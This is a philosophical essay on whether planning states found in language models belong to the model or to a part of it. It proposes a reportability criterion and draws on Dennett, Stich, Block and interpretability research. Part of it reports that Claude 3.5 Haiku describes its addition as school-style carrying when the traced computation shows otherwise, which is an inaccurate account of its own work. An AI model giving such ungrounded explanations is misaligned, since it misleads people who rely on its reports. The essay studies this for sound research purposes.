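# Reportability as a Criterion for Personal-Level Planning in Language Models

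## What does it mean for a plan to belong to a person rather than to a part?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. Since 2025, researchers have found states inside some of these models that represent a word the model has not yet written and influence the words leading up to it. In the best-known case, a rhyme is settled before the model begins the line. Researchers call these states plans. Ordinarily, a plan belongs to someone, such as a person planning a trip, and explains what that person goes on to do. It is much less clear who or what in a language model could own a plan. One proposed test, the reportability criterion, attributes a state to a whole subject if the subject can put the state's content into words and use it in reasoning. To judge this test, we need a distinction from the philosophy of mind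 and a rough picture of how the models work.

### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

A woman decides to go shopping before lunch. She writes a list, checks when the shop closes and leaves at eleven. We can explain why she left then by citing what she wanted and what she believed about the opening hours. In the shop she reaches for a jar, and her fingers open to roughly the jar's width while her hand is still moving towards it. To explain that, we describe her visual system, motor commands and muscles. She planned the trip but not the width of her grip, which a part of her prepared.

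Daniel Dennett named these two kinds of explanation in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, quotes his original contrast between a level that deals with people, what they feel and what they do, and a "sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Dennett used pain as his example. He argued that once we have said that a person is in pain, knows where it hurts and reacted because of it, we can explain nothing more at the level of persons, and any further explanation must be about nerves and brains instead. Hornsby traces this idea to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who both held that philosophers go wrong when they answer questions about persons by describing inner machinery.

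Dennett drew the distinction for a practical reason, which Drayson describes in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*. Psychologists of the 1960s had begun to explain a capacity, such as seeing depth, by splitting it into smaller capacities and assigning each to a subsystem that "discriminates" or "evaluates". Critics thought this was confused. They argued that a person thinks but her parts do not, just as water is wet but its hydrogen atoms are not. Philosophers call the alleged mistake the mereological fallacy. The critics also saw a regress. If a small intelligent agent inside the head explains a person's intelligence, something has to explain the agent's intelligence too.

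Dennett answered the charge about parts by arguing that some parts of a person do behave enough like a person for the same words to apply. He argued that the regress stops if each subsystem breaks down into less intelligent ones, until the lowest do work so simple that describing it takes no mental words. An explanation could therefore be both psychological and subpersonal. According to Drayson, this defence helped make room for cognitive science, which explains people's abilities by computations over internal representations. Researchers who now say that some component of a network represents Texas rely on the same defence, whether or not they have Dennett in mind.

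Drayson stresses that Dennett distinguished two types of explanation, personal and subpersonal. Sorting *states* into the same two categories requires a further claim about how the explanations connect. For example, if each belief a person holds corresponds to some state of a subsystem, the same state can appear in both explanations. A "personal-level state" is thus shorthand for a state that one attributes to the whole subject, as in "she plans to leave early". A subpersonal state explains how a part works, and the subject may have no access to it. "Personal" doesn't have to mean human, and many cognitive scientists would attribute a personal level to rats.

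Hornsby also warns against reading the distinction as merely one between wholes and parts. A mass of gas is a whole and its molecules are parts, but nobody credits either with reasons, and the pressure of the whole gas doesn't belong to any person. For Hornsby, the personal level is where an action can be understood through what someone felt, wanted or believed. Drayson doubts that this was Dennett's original point and attributes it to the later "Pittsburgh school" of philosophers, who tied the personal level to norms of rationality. The gas example holds whichever of them is right about Dennett. It also applies to language models, because a state could affect everything a network outputs without being anybody's plan. Both readings require a subject, and it is not obvious where to find one in a language model.

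### How a language model produces text

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process the information at each position. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

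One such run is a forward pass. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) notes that a model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, unlike a human speaker, who can stop and think. (A model can write out intermediate steps, but those steps are themselves text.) Attention, however, lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, so a result computed at one word can help predict a word ten places later. Training can favour this, because an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computations at the positions before it. A plan inside the network would need some such way to carry information forward.

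In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then produce a post-trained model by training the base model to act as a helpful assistant, mostly on dialogues between a user and a speaker labelled as the assistant.

A base model has to predict people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a network must in some sense keep track of what David wants, but no one would attribute his ambition to the network. Marks and colleagues think of the assistant in a chat in the same way, as a character called the Assistant, whose lines the network produces and whom post-training refines. They consider it sensible to speak of the character's beliefs and goals, but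 risky to speak that way of the network. "The model" might therefore mean either the predictor, the network that computes the next token, or the character, the speaker whose words the network produces.

A model and the character it plays may not be as separate as an author and a figure in a novel. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They had five post-trained models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the others. Every model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The one base model they tested this way showed almost no difference. Post-trained models also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first token of a reply to an open-ended request, and their entropy rose when the experimenters forced the reply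 to begin on another topic.

Asvin G. and Lindsey read this as a shift from simulating a character towards "enacting" one, where the outputs function as the network's own actions. The effect was strongest for the default Assistant, which fits that reading. But it also appeared when the models played a pirate or a scientist, and part of it seems to come from a simpler mechanism that lowers uncertainty whenever the incoming text is unsurprising. The results give a reason to think post-training can blur the line between predictor and character without erasing it.

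### Reading a state and testing what it does

An activation is thousands of unlabeled numbers. The simplest way to read one is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some fact from it, such as the topic of the text or a word that comes later. Probes take little compute, but they can mislead. A powerful probe may compute the answer rather than reading it from the activation, and even a probe that only reads the activation may pick up information that the network carries but never uses.

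Most of the network's individual units (its "neurons") respond to several unrelated things, so looking at them one by one doesn't help much. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the activity of the first with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these new units, called features, respond to something a person can recognise, and researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them most. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They then drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contributed to one another and to a particular output. For a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin.

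Such a graph is best treated as a hypothesis about the original model, because it directly describes only the substitute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, reports that the largest substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as that model in about half of cases. Researchers can add corrections that make the outputs match exactly for any single prompt, but the substitute may still produce the output by a different mechanism. The method also takes as given where attention moves information and doesn't explain why. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

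To test the hypothesis, researchers change the original network and observe the effect. They can ablate a feature by setting it to zero, steer the model by adding or subtracting the pattern for a concept while it runs, or swap one concept for another. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and switched on those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence as a string, there would be no reason for swapping the states to produce the right capital. A memorised shortcut could still run alongside, and they found signs of one. Too strong an intervention can also ruin the output, which is then poor evidence about what the internal state was doing before the change.

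### From predicting a word to planning for it

Suppose a model is writing "Merry Christmas and a happy new year" in a greeting card. A probe at "Merry" might well recover the word "year", since the phrase nearly always ends that way. If we deleted whatever state carries "year" at that point, the model would probably still write "Christmas and a happy new", because each of those words follows from the ones before it. The model would not have needed its early prediction of "year" to choose the words leading up to it.

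A planning state is an internal state that represents a later output and influences the outputs before it. For example, a model might write "For pudding we had an apple tart". If a state representing "apple" is active before the article and leads the model to write "an", and if replacing it with a state for "plum" yields "a plum tart", then the "apple" state is a planning state.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that, given an input of *n* tokens, some state causes the model to produce a particular token or concept *t* at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1. The second, backward planning, requires that the same state also causes the model to produce a context that *t* fits. They tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally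 ends with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and ablating such features made the correct "an" less likely.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the accountant feature simply favours the token "an" by association. When they boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect shrank a great deal, so much of the influence must pass through intermediate steps, including features that promote the article. The plan is very short, only one word ahead of the noun, but it meets both conditions. They also observed that the feature seems to represent only the word, whether or not the context involves planning. It therefore counts as a plan because of its role in that sentence rather than its content.

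Requiring backward influence excludes much that looks like foresight. Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a later word may be readable early. The network may compute something now because it will be useful later (pre-caching), or what helps with the present token may also happen to help with later ones (breadcrumbs). To tell these apart, they trained some "myopic" networks in which errors on later tokens could not adjust earlier computations. On an artificial task built to reward preparation, ordinary networks did far better than myopic ones. On natural language, the gap was small for a model the size of GPT-2, which suggests breadcrumbs, though the gap grew with scale. Even pre-caching is not by itself planning in the sense above, because a stored result need not alter any word before the one it was stored for.

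Large models, too, can carry information about a later word without using it to plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen-3 models up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models up to 70 billion hold information about an upcoming rhyme at the line break, but still rely on the last word of the previous line as they write. If we had used only a probe, we would have counted that information as a plan.

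Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied a similar standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* and found planning in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as it wrote code. In one task the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" in the code. A feature pointing to that "1" was active a few tokens earlier, before the model wrote the comma leading up to it. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its test. On similar tasks, and sometimes from one token to the next, the same model improvised. The base version also planned, but less successfully, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refines planning without creating it.

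That last finding makes it awkward to say that every planning state belongs to the Assistant, since some of the machinery existed before anyone trained the Assistant. But it doesn't rule out the character as their owner. A base model writing code is already producing the words of some imagined programmer, and after post-training the Assistant may use the same machinery, much as a person's plans use brain circuits that existed before those plans.

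The definition of a planning state doesn't settle whose plan it is, because it mentions only representations and their effects. When the shopper reaches for the jar, a state of her motor system anticipates the grasp and shapes the movement that comes before it. That state would meet a very similar definition, but the shopper planned nothing about her fingers. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where the agency in an AI assistant lies. At one end, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant; at the other, it resembles an operating system that runs a simulated person and has no aims itself. When researchers find a state that represents a word in advance and influences the sentence leading up to it, is that the character's plan, the model's plan, or only the work of a part?

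## What does the reportability criterion say, and why accept it?

If asked, the shopper can say that she means to leave at eleven, and she can work things out from that, such as whether she has time to phone her sister first. She can't say how far apart her fingers will be when they reach the jar. Under the reportability criterion, this difference marks which plans belong to her. The criterion draws on work by Stephen Stich, Ned Block, Daniel Dennett and Gareth Evans, mostly about belief and consciousness, so applying that work to plans takes some extra steps.

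### Beliefs and the states behind them

After seeing a few examples, someone who has never studied linguistics can consistently sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, but she can't explain how she decides. Something in her must carry information about the grammar of her language, perhaps as stored rules, yet it seems wrong to say that she believes those rules. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, used this example to introduce what he called subdoxastic states, which help to produce a person's beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

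Stich thought that two features of beliefs explain why we don't count the stored rules of grammar as beliefs. The first is access, which means that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so when asked, and will be conscious of it when she turns her attention to it. Speakers don't assent to the rules of their grammar in this way. The second is inferential integration, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield new ones. If a speaker's language system stores some rule *r*, and she comes to believe that Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken if *r* holds, she still won't conclude that he is mistaken, because the stored rule leads only to beliefs about sentences. A linguist who explicitly believes *r* probably will draw that conclusion.

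Another of Stich's examples is harder to classify. The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, but Stich didn't think they had access to the information all along. He thought the question would prompt them to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name retrieves a belief she already has. His reason was that the men's earlier state had so little effect on their reasoning. A man who noticed that the earlobes were also larger would not have combined the two facts and concluded that several features had grown. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the information was accessible before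 anyone asked.

Gilbert Harman had argued for a much wider notion of belief. He held that we infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlap, and that we have some reason to call whatever we use in inference a belief, including the stimulation of the retina. Stich agreed that something like inference may occur in such perception, but he concluded that states other than beliefs can take part in it. The same reply applies to the network that passed from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Its steps look like an inference, but it doesn't follow that the model believes Dallas is in Texas. To establish that, we would need to know what else the internal state that represents Texas can do.

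Later writers relabelled Stich's two kinds of state "personal" and "subpersonal", as Drayson points out, although he was not drawing Dennett's distinction. She argues in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012) that people who apply those labels to states are often making a genuine distinction, but that it is best understood as Stich's. The reportability criterion also sorts states, so it rests on his assumption that beliefs and plans correspond to inner states.

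### Whose access?

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) built Stich's idea into a definition. A state is access-conscious if being in it makes a representation of its content ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block contrasted this with phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. The reportability criterion uses only access, so a state could meet it whether or not the subject experiences anything.

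Block's main example was blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Block chose not to count such a guess as access, because the patient can't reason from the information until he hears his own guess and believes it, and by then he is in a different state. Block then imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge that there is an X in his blind field comes to mind without any visual experience of the X. No such patient seems to exist, but if one did, he could report the X and reason from it, so his state would meet the criterion.

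Dennett had linked awareness to speech much earlier, in *Content and Consciousness*, where he distinguished two senses of awareness. In the first, a person is aware of something when its content reaches the system that produces her speech. In the second, she is aware of it when its content guides her current behaviour. A driver deep in conversation may steer round a pothole that she could not have mentioned, so she is aware of it only in the second sense. Richard Rorty, in a paper reprinted in *Mind, Language, and Metaphilosophy* (2014), agreed that we need two senses of awareness but thought Dennett had drawn the distinction wrongly.

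Mandik (2011) explains in *Dennett's 1969 account of introspective infallibility* that Dennett also wanted to show, without appealing to an immaterial mind, how we can be certain of what we are thinking. The reportability criterion can't adopt that part of his account, because if nobody could be wrong about what they were thinking, we would have no reason to check whether a report comes from the state it describes.

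In his later essay *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett added that the access that matters belongs to the person and not to any of her parts. This is why access seems relevant to ownership. Parts of a brain are always passing information to one another, and the shopper's visual system gives her motor system "access" to the width of the jar without giving it to her. But this doesn't give us a way to recognise a person's access. The system that produces speech is also a part, and it isn't obvious why a content that reached only that system would belong to the person any more than one that reached only her hand.

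People can usually also reason from what they can report, and this seems to make the difference. Stich noticed that access and inferential integration go together and suspected a common mechanism, though he admitted he had no argument for one. The criterion requires both, so it doesn't depend on whether they share a mechanism.

### One piece of information, many uses

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out an argument Evans made in 1981 about how much a subject must be able to do with a piece of information before we attribute it to her. A rat that has fallen ill after eating some food will avoid that food afterwards. If we say the rat believes the food is poisonous, the only thing this "belief" ever leads it to do is avoid the food. A person with the same belief might avoid the food, keep it away from her family, swallow a little to get out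 of an obligation, or take small daily doses in the hope of becoming immune, depending on what else she believes and wants. In the rat's case, the word "belief" adds nothing to saying that the rat got ill from the food and now avoids it.

A speaker's grammar does even worse on this test. Her stored rules serve only to produce beliefs about what sentences mean, and Wright cannot say what desire they combine with or what else she would do with them if she wanted something different. He can at least imagine a rat that carried the food to a rival's feeding place, kept its young away from the food and slipped some into the experimenter's tea. We would then begin to have a reason to speak of belief. The imagined rat does not speak, so the argument supports a requirement about use but does not by itself support one about speech.

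The argument applies less clearly to plans. An intention not to eat something seems to show only in not eating it. Wright replies that people also reveal an intention when they try and fail, and when they do something that they wrongly think will help. They can also think of several ways to carry it out and switch to another when one is blocked. A planning state that pushed a system towards one output by one fixed route would have none of this flexibility.

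Evans placed a related demand on thought, the generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* describes it as the claim that anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*, for a reasonable range of alternatives. Someone who can think that the shop is open must be able to think that the shop is crowded and that the bank is open. If she couldn't recombine the parts of a thought like this, it is hard to see how she could use it in a way that nothing had prepared her for. *The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. The reportability criterion needs only a weak constraint, since it requires some new uses and not every possible combination. It doesn't specify how many, and Stich's notion of isolation is also a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases.

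### The criterion in three clauses

Put together, these ideas give the following test. A state of a subject S, with content *p*, is a personal-level state of S if:

1. S can report *p* when asked;
2. the report is grounded in the state, which means that the state causes the report and that the report would change if the state changed;
3. S can use *p* as a premise in tasks other than the ones the state formed to serve.

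A case of repression shows why clause 1 is included. A man has repressed the belief that his father despised him. He reasons from it when choosing his friends and career but sincerely denies it when asked, so only the report is missing. Stich was prepared to count such a state as a belief given evidence that some mechanism was blocking the man's access to it, but he was much more reluctant to accept beliefs that are by nature closed to awareness and report. For a subject that can talk, then, a missing report needs a special explanation. Without one, we should suspect that separate parts of the man are using the information, rather than the man himself.

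Clause 2 deals with subjects whose reports are correct but do not depend on the state they describe. A linguist might learn a rule of English from a textbook when her language system also stores that rule. She can state the rule and use it freely in reasoning. But if an injury altered the stored rule, she would still state the textbook version. Her belief therefore meets the criterion and the stored rule does not, although they have the same content. Similarly, a language model trained on many texts about language models could describe one of its own states correctly without that state influencing the description. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic makes a similar causal link one of the conditions for introspection in a model.

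A subject could also give a grounded report of some information but be unable to do anything else with it. A discussion on the Brains blog that borrows Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person with conscious access to a principle of syntax that remains cut off from her other beliefs. She is disposed to judge that the principle holds, and she believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but she isn't disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. She fails only clause 3, because she can report the principle but can't reason with it.

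Testing clause 3 takes care because a report can create the ability being tested. The blindsight patient can reason from his guess once he has heard it. A language model can also reason from a word once it has written it, even if the original state was isolated. To show that the original state meets clause 3, an experimenter has to find the model using that state in a new task before the model has written down its content.

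The criterion is stated with "if" rather than "only if" to allow for animals that cannot speak. Block wanted his account to allow chimpanzees to have access-conscious states, so he did not make readiness for speech a necessary condition and gave it the least weight of his three conditions. He still thought it was often the best practical guide. Drayson gives a human example in *Personal/subpersonal distinction*. English speakers reliably say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", and we might credit the speaker herself with that ability although she is unaware of having it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a test based on how well a state is integrated into behaviour. A state that fails the reportability criterion may still belong to the subject, but we would need some other reason to say so.

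### Able to report, whether or not anyone asks

Drayson points out that we credit people with beliefs they have never reflected on or put into words, such as the belief that oranges are not green. Clause 1 allows for such beliefs because it only requires that S *can* report *p*. Stich, too, described access in terms of what would happen if someone asked a normal subject in suitable conditions. Someone who is paralysed, lying or choosing to keep quiet still has access to their beliefs.

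Block's word for this readiness was "poised". Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes it to mean that the state is disposed to play its role in a certain way. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to artificial networks in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they describe a model's reportable states as those it is ready to report if asked, whether or not it ever reports them.

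This makes the criterion harder to test than it looks. A subject who doesn't answer may still have access to the state, because something else may have prevented the answer. And as the men with the photographs showed, a correct answer may come from a belief that the question produced. An experimenter needs evidence that the state existed before the question and that the answer depends on that state.

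### What a report can be about

Suppose a woman driving home intends to turn left after the bridge. Her passenger asks what she has in mind, and she says, "The left turn after the bridge." This is a content report, which describes only what her state is about. She might have the same turn in mind if she were remembering last week's drive or imagining a different way home. If she adds that she is going to take the turn, she gives an attitude report, which describes the state's role. If her passenger asks how she settled on the turn and she says that the ring road is slow at this hour, she gives a process report, which describes how the state came about.

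Her process report may well be false. Perhaps she has turned left there every weekday for years and would have done so today even if the ring road had been empty. She is still right that she has the left turn in mind and intends to take it.

Subjects can give one kind of report without being able to give another. Stich observed that toddlers will agree that something is so when they believe it, but often can't answer "Do you believe that?" They can report the content of a belief before they can report the attitude. The adults he described sorting sentences could say that a sentence was grammatical, and that they believed it was, but not how they had reached that judgement.

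People can also be sincerely wrong about their own mental processes. Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, describes skilled blind people who could detect obstacles in their path. Many of them thought sound played no significant role, but their ability collapsed when experimenters stopped up their ears. They had been relying on cues such as the noise of shoes on a hard floor or of snapping fingers. Dehaene and colleagues mention a similar effect, choice blindness, as one of many well-documented cases in which people invent an account of their own mental processes.

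A plan meets the criterion only if its subject can report both its content and that it is a plan. If the driver found that "left" kept coming to mind but couldn't tell whether she was about to turn or was only remembering directions, she would have access to a thought about turning but not to her intention. Clause 2 applies to both reports. If her planned turn changed from left to right, her answer about where she is going should change too. If she dropped the intention but kept thinking about the turn, she should stop saying that she is going to take it. Clause 3 requires that she can also use the plan for other purposes, such as working out when she'll be home or whether she will pass a chemist on the way.

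The criterion does not require a subject to report correctly how it formed a belief or intention, because that requirement would exclude beliefs and intentions that plainly belong to people. A speaker's judgement that a sentence is grammatical belongs to her even though she has no idea how she made it, and the driver's plan is hers even if she is mistaken about why she formed it. A subject can give a false account of how it reached an answer and still be able to report the answer and reason with it.

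## Why does a model's account of its arithmetic differ from how it adds?

When asked for the sum of 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got that, it says it used the method schools teach, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind the answer, they found little that matched this account. The mismatch does not necessarily mean that the model itself doesn't do arithmetic, or that some part of it works out the sum while the model only talks about it.

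### Two pathways to 95

In the trace, the network uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results and writes 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

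Lindsey and colleagues call the middle feature in each pathway a lookup table, because it links a pair of inputs directly to a property of their sum. Many people add single digits in a similar way, having memorised that 6 and 9 make 15. The researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what it responded to. This makes their labels more reliable than ones based on a sample of texts.

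The model's explanation is partly right, since part of the network does pair the 6 with the 9. But the trace shows no 1 carried from the units to the tens, and no separate sum of the tens digits. The network doesn't need either, because the size estimate already puts the answer in the nineties.

Anthropic's researchers tested the trace by changing the network. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit pathway shut down, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which is about the right size and ends in the digit that adding 9 to 9 would give. When they suppressed the rough-size features instead, the size estimate failed and the last-digit pathway kept working. A single chain of steps, in which the tens digit depends on a carry from the units, would not easily produce this pattern. One result fits less neatly, since suppressing the final 9 gave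 91, where adding 6 to 6 would have suggested 92.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that contained no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so predicting the year of volume 36 means adding 36 to 1959, which has the same last digits and gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 to 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They could not say how the network recognises that a citation calls for addition.

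Lindsey and colleagues repeated the trace in the conversation where the model explained itself, and they found the same features behind "95" as in the bare sum. But they traced only the causes of the answer, not the causes of the words "carried the 1", which is a more important gap for the question of self-report. The claim that the explanation is ungrounded is therefore an inference from its mismatch with the traced computation. The inference is good because steps that did not occur can't have caused a description of them, but a direct test would suppress one of the pathways and check whether the explanation changes.

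The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe the method taught in school, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever circuits gave correct answers. Nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the circuits.

### Could the model be carrying after all?

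A carry could still exist in the part of Haiku's activity that the trace did not capture. Researchers have looked for carries in other models, and it is surprisingly easy to mistake something else for one.

In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating variables inside networks, researchers searched a Llama model for a state that records whether there is a 1 to carry. They moved activations between pairs of sums, one with a carry and one without, and at first seemed to find the state in the middle layers. But in those pairs the carry always came with a particular tens digit in the answer, so they had probably found the tens digit. When they used random pairs, in which the carry couldn't be inferred from the answer, the method failed completely.

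Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of Olmo-3-7B from several stages of its training. Probes could recover the carries from the model's activations at every layer. Dalton then tried to change the carries, using 64 pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One technique produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of the pairs in the final version of the model and 1.6% in an early one. Another never produced it. Dalton notes that the model may store carries in a form too scattered for these techniques to change. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the circuits for different digits work largely independently, and concludes that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

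Probes can therefore detect information about carries in at least some models, but these experiments don't establish that a network uses it as the school method requires. In Haiku's case, the explanation "carried the 1" is probably false, although the evidence comes from one closely studied sum.

### The answer and the method

The reportability criterion has to be applied separately to the sum and to the steps that produced it. The model can report the sum, because it says "95" when asked. The report is grounded, because the answer changed when researchers changed the states that determine the last digit.

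The model must also be able to use a sum in some other task before writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a line of code that multiplies the sum of 4 and 5 by 3, and it correctly wrote 27 without first writing 9. In the graph, the features for adding 4 and 5 pushed the model towards writing "9", but because a multiplication was still to come, they also fed a later step that used the 9 to reach 27. This is a single graph, which the researchers call suggestive, but Dehaene and colleagues describe similar unwritten intermediate results in a newer Claude model. It is reasonable to think that Haiku can use 95 in the same way, and if so, the sum meets the criterion.

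Haiku's account of its addition leaves out the estimate near 92 and the table of last digits, and includes other steps in their place. The last-digit feature is less isolated than the stored rules of grammar in Stich's example, since it works in citations and tables of figures as well as in sums. But as far as anyone has shown, it does the same job everywhere, supplying the last digit of a sum, and in that respect it resembles the supposed belief of Evans's rat.

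The model's ungrounded report of how it added casts doubt only on whether the steps are personal-level. The report was about the method, so it isn't evidence against the model's grasp of the sum. To conclude that the model's "arithmetic" fails the criterion and is therefore not personal-level is to overlook that the word could mean either the answer or the method. Even for the steps, failing the criterion doesn't prove that they are subpersonal.

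Haiku can also state the school rule for carrying, and it could presumably follow the rule if a user asked it to write out a long addition. Like the linguist with her textbook rule, it gives a correct method and is wrong only in presenting it as the one it used.

### People who misreport their methods

If a false account of the method disqualified an answer, many human answers would be disqualified too. The closest human parallel is an arithmetic experiment with German second graders, which Siegler and Stern published in 1998 and Siegler (2006) describes in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*. Once a week for eight weeks, the children solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can solve by working through the whole calculation or by noticing that the last two numbers cancel. After each problem, the experimenters asked the children how they had solved it.

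The experimenters counted a child as using an unreported shortcut if she answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating, but said she had added and subtracted. Of the 39 children, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session and went on to the main experiment. Almost 90% of these used it before they first reported it. In the group that practised mainly on problems of this kind, children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it, compared with 9% of trials over the whole experiment.

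The solution times suggest that the children used the shortcut before they reported it. A quick child might have done the full calculation in four seconds, but the average time fell from 12 seconds to under 3 when the children first used the unreported shortcut, and it's unlikely that they suddenly became four times faster at the old method. They also had the words to describe the shortcut, since most of them could do so within a few more trials. Until then, like Haiku, they described the ordinary method after using another one. We would still attribute the answer "18" to the child, not just to some part of the child.

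In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that such errors are common in adults. In an example they took from the psychologist George Miller, a woman asked for her mother's maiden name answers at once, but when asked how she came up with it, she can only say that it came to her. People explain their choices and opinions fluently, however, and Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they get these explanations from general theories about what usually causes what. A person asked why she likes someone considers what would make anyone like him and gives that as her reason, which is correct whenever the usual cause was also the real one.

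This is very close to what Lindsey and colleagues propose for Haiku. On either account, even a true explanation could be ungrounded. A model that did add by carrying might still say so only because people describe addition that way.

In one study that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one. They could report their current opinion but not that it had changed. A control group, whose opinions had not moved, remembered them accurately.

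Other studies in the review indicate that people cannot always report the results of their mental processes either. In an experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues, people who had been given only a weak reason to accept a second round of electric shocks learned better during it and reacted less to the shocks physically than people given a good reason. The researchers thought these people had decided the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. If they did make such a judgement, they couldn't report it, and the criterion gives us no reason to attribute it to them. Each result therefore needs its own evidence that it can be reported.

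It is still disputed how far the review supports a general distrust of introspection. In its best-known experiment, shoppers chose between stockings and explained their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of this experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper may know which pair she prefers and why she thinks it better without knowing everything that influenced her.

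### Choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had not chosen, and asked them to explain their choice.

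Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between these explanations and those for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had. A few instead praised a feature of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile missing from the photograph in their hand, so the original choice still had some effect on their explanations.

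Dehaene and colleagues compare Haiku's account of addition with choice blindness. The comparison is fair for the reasons people gave, but participants who accepted the swapped photograph were also wrong about which face they had chosen. They had reported their choice correctly when they pointed. A moment later, what they said depended on the photograph in front of them and would have been much the same whichever face they had picked. The same person can therefore give a grounded report of a choice and then an ungrounded one within seconds. Similarly, a model's grounded "95" at one point in a conversation would not guarantee that its later statements about what it had in mind were grounded.

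### Working that is written down

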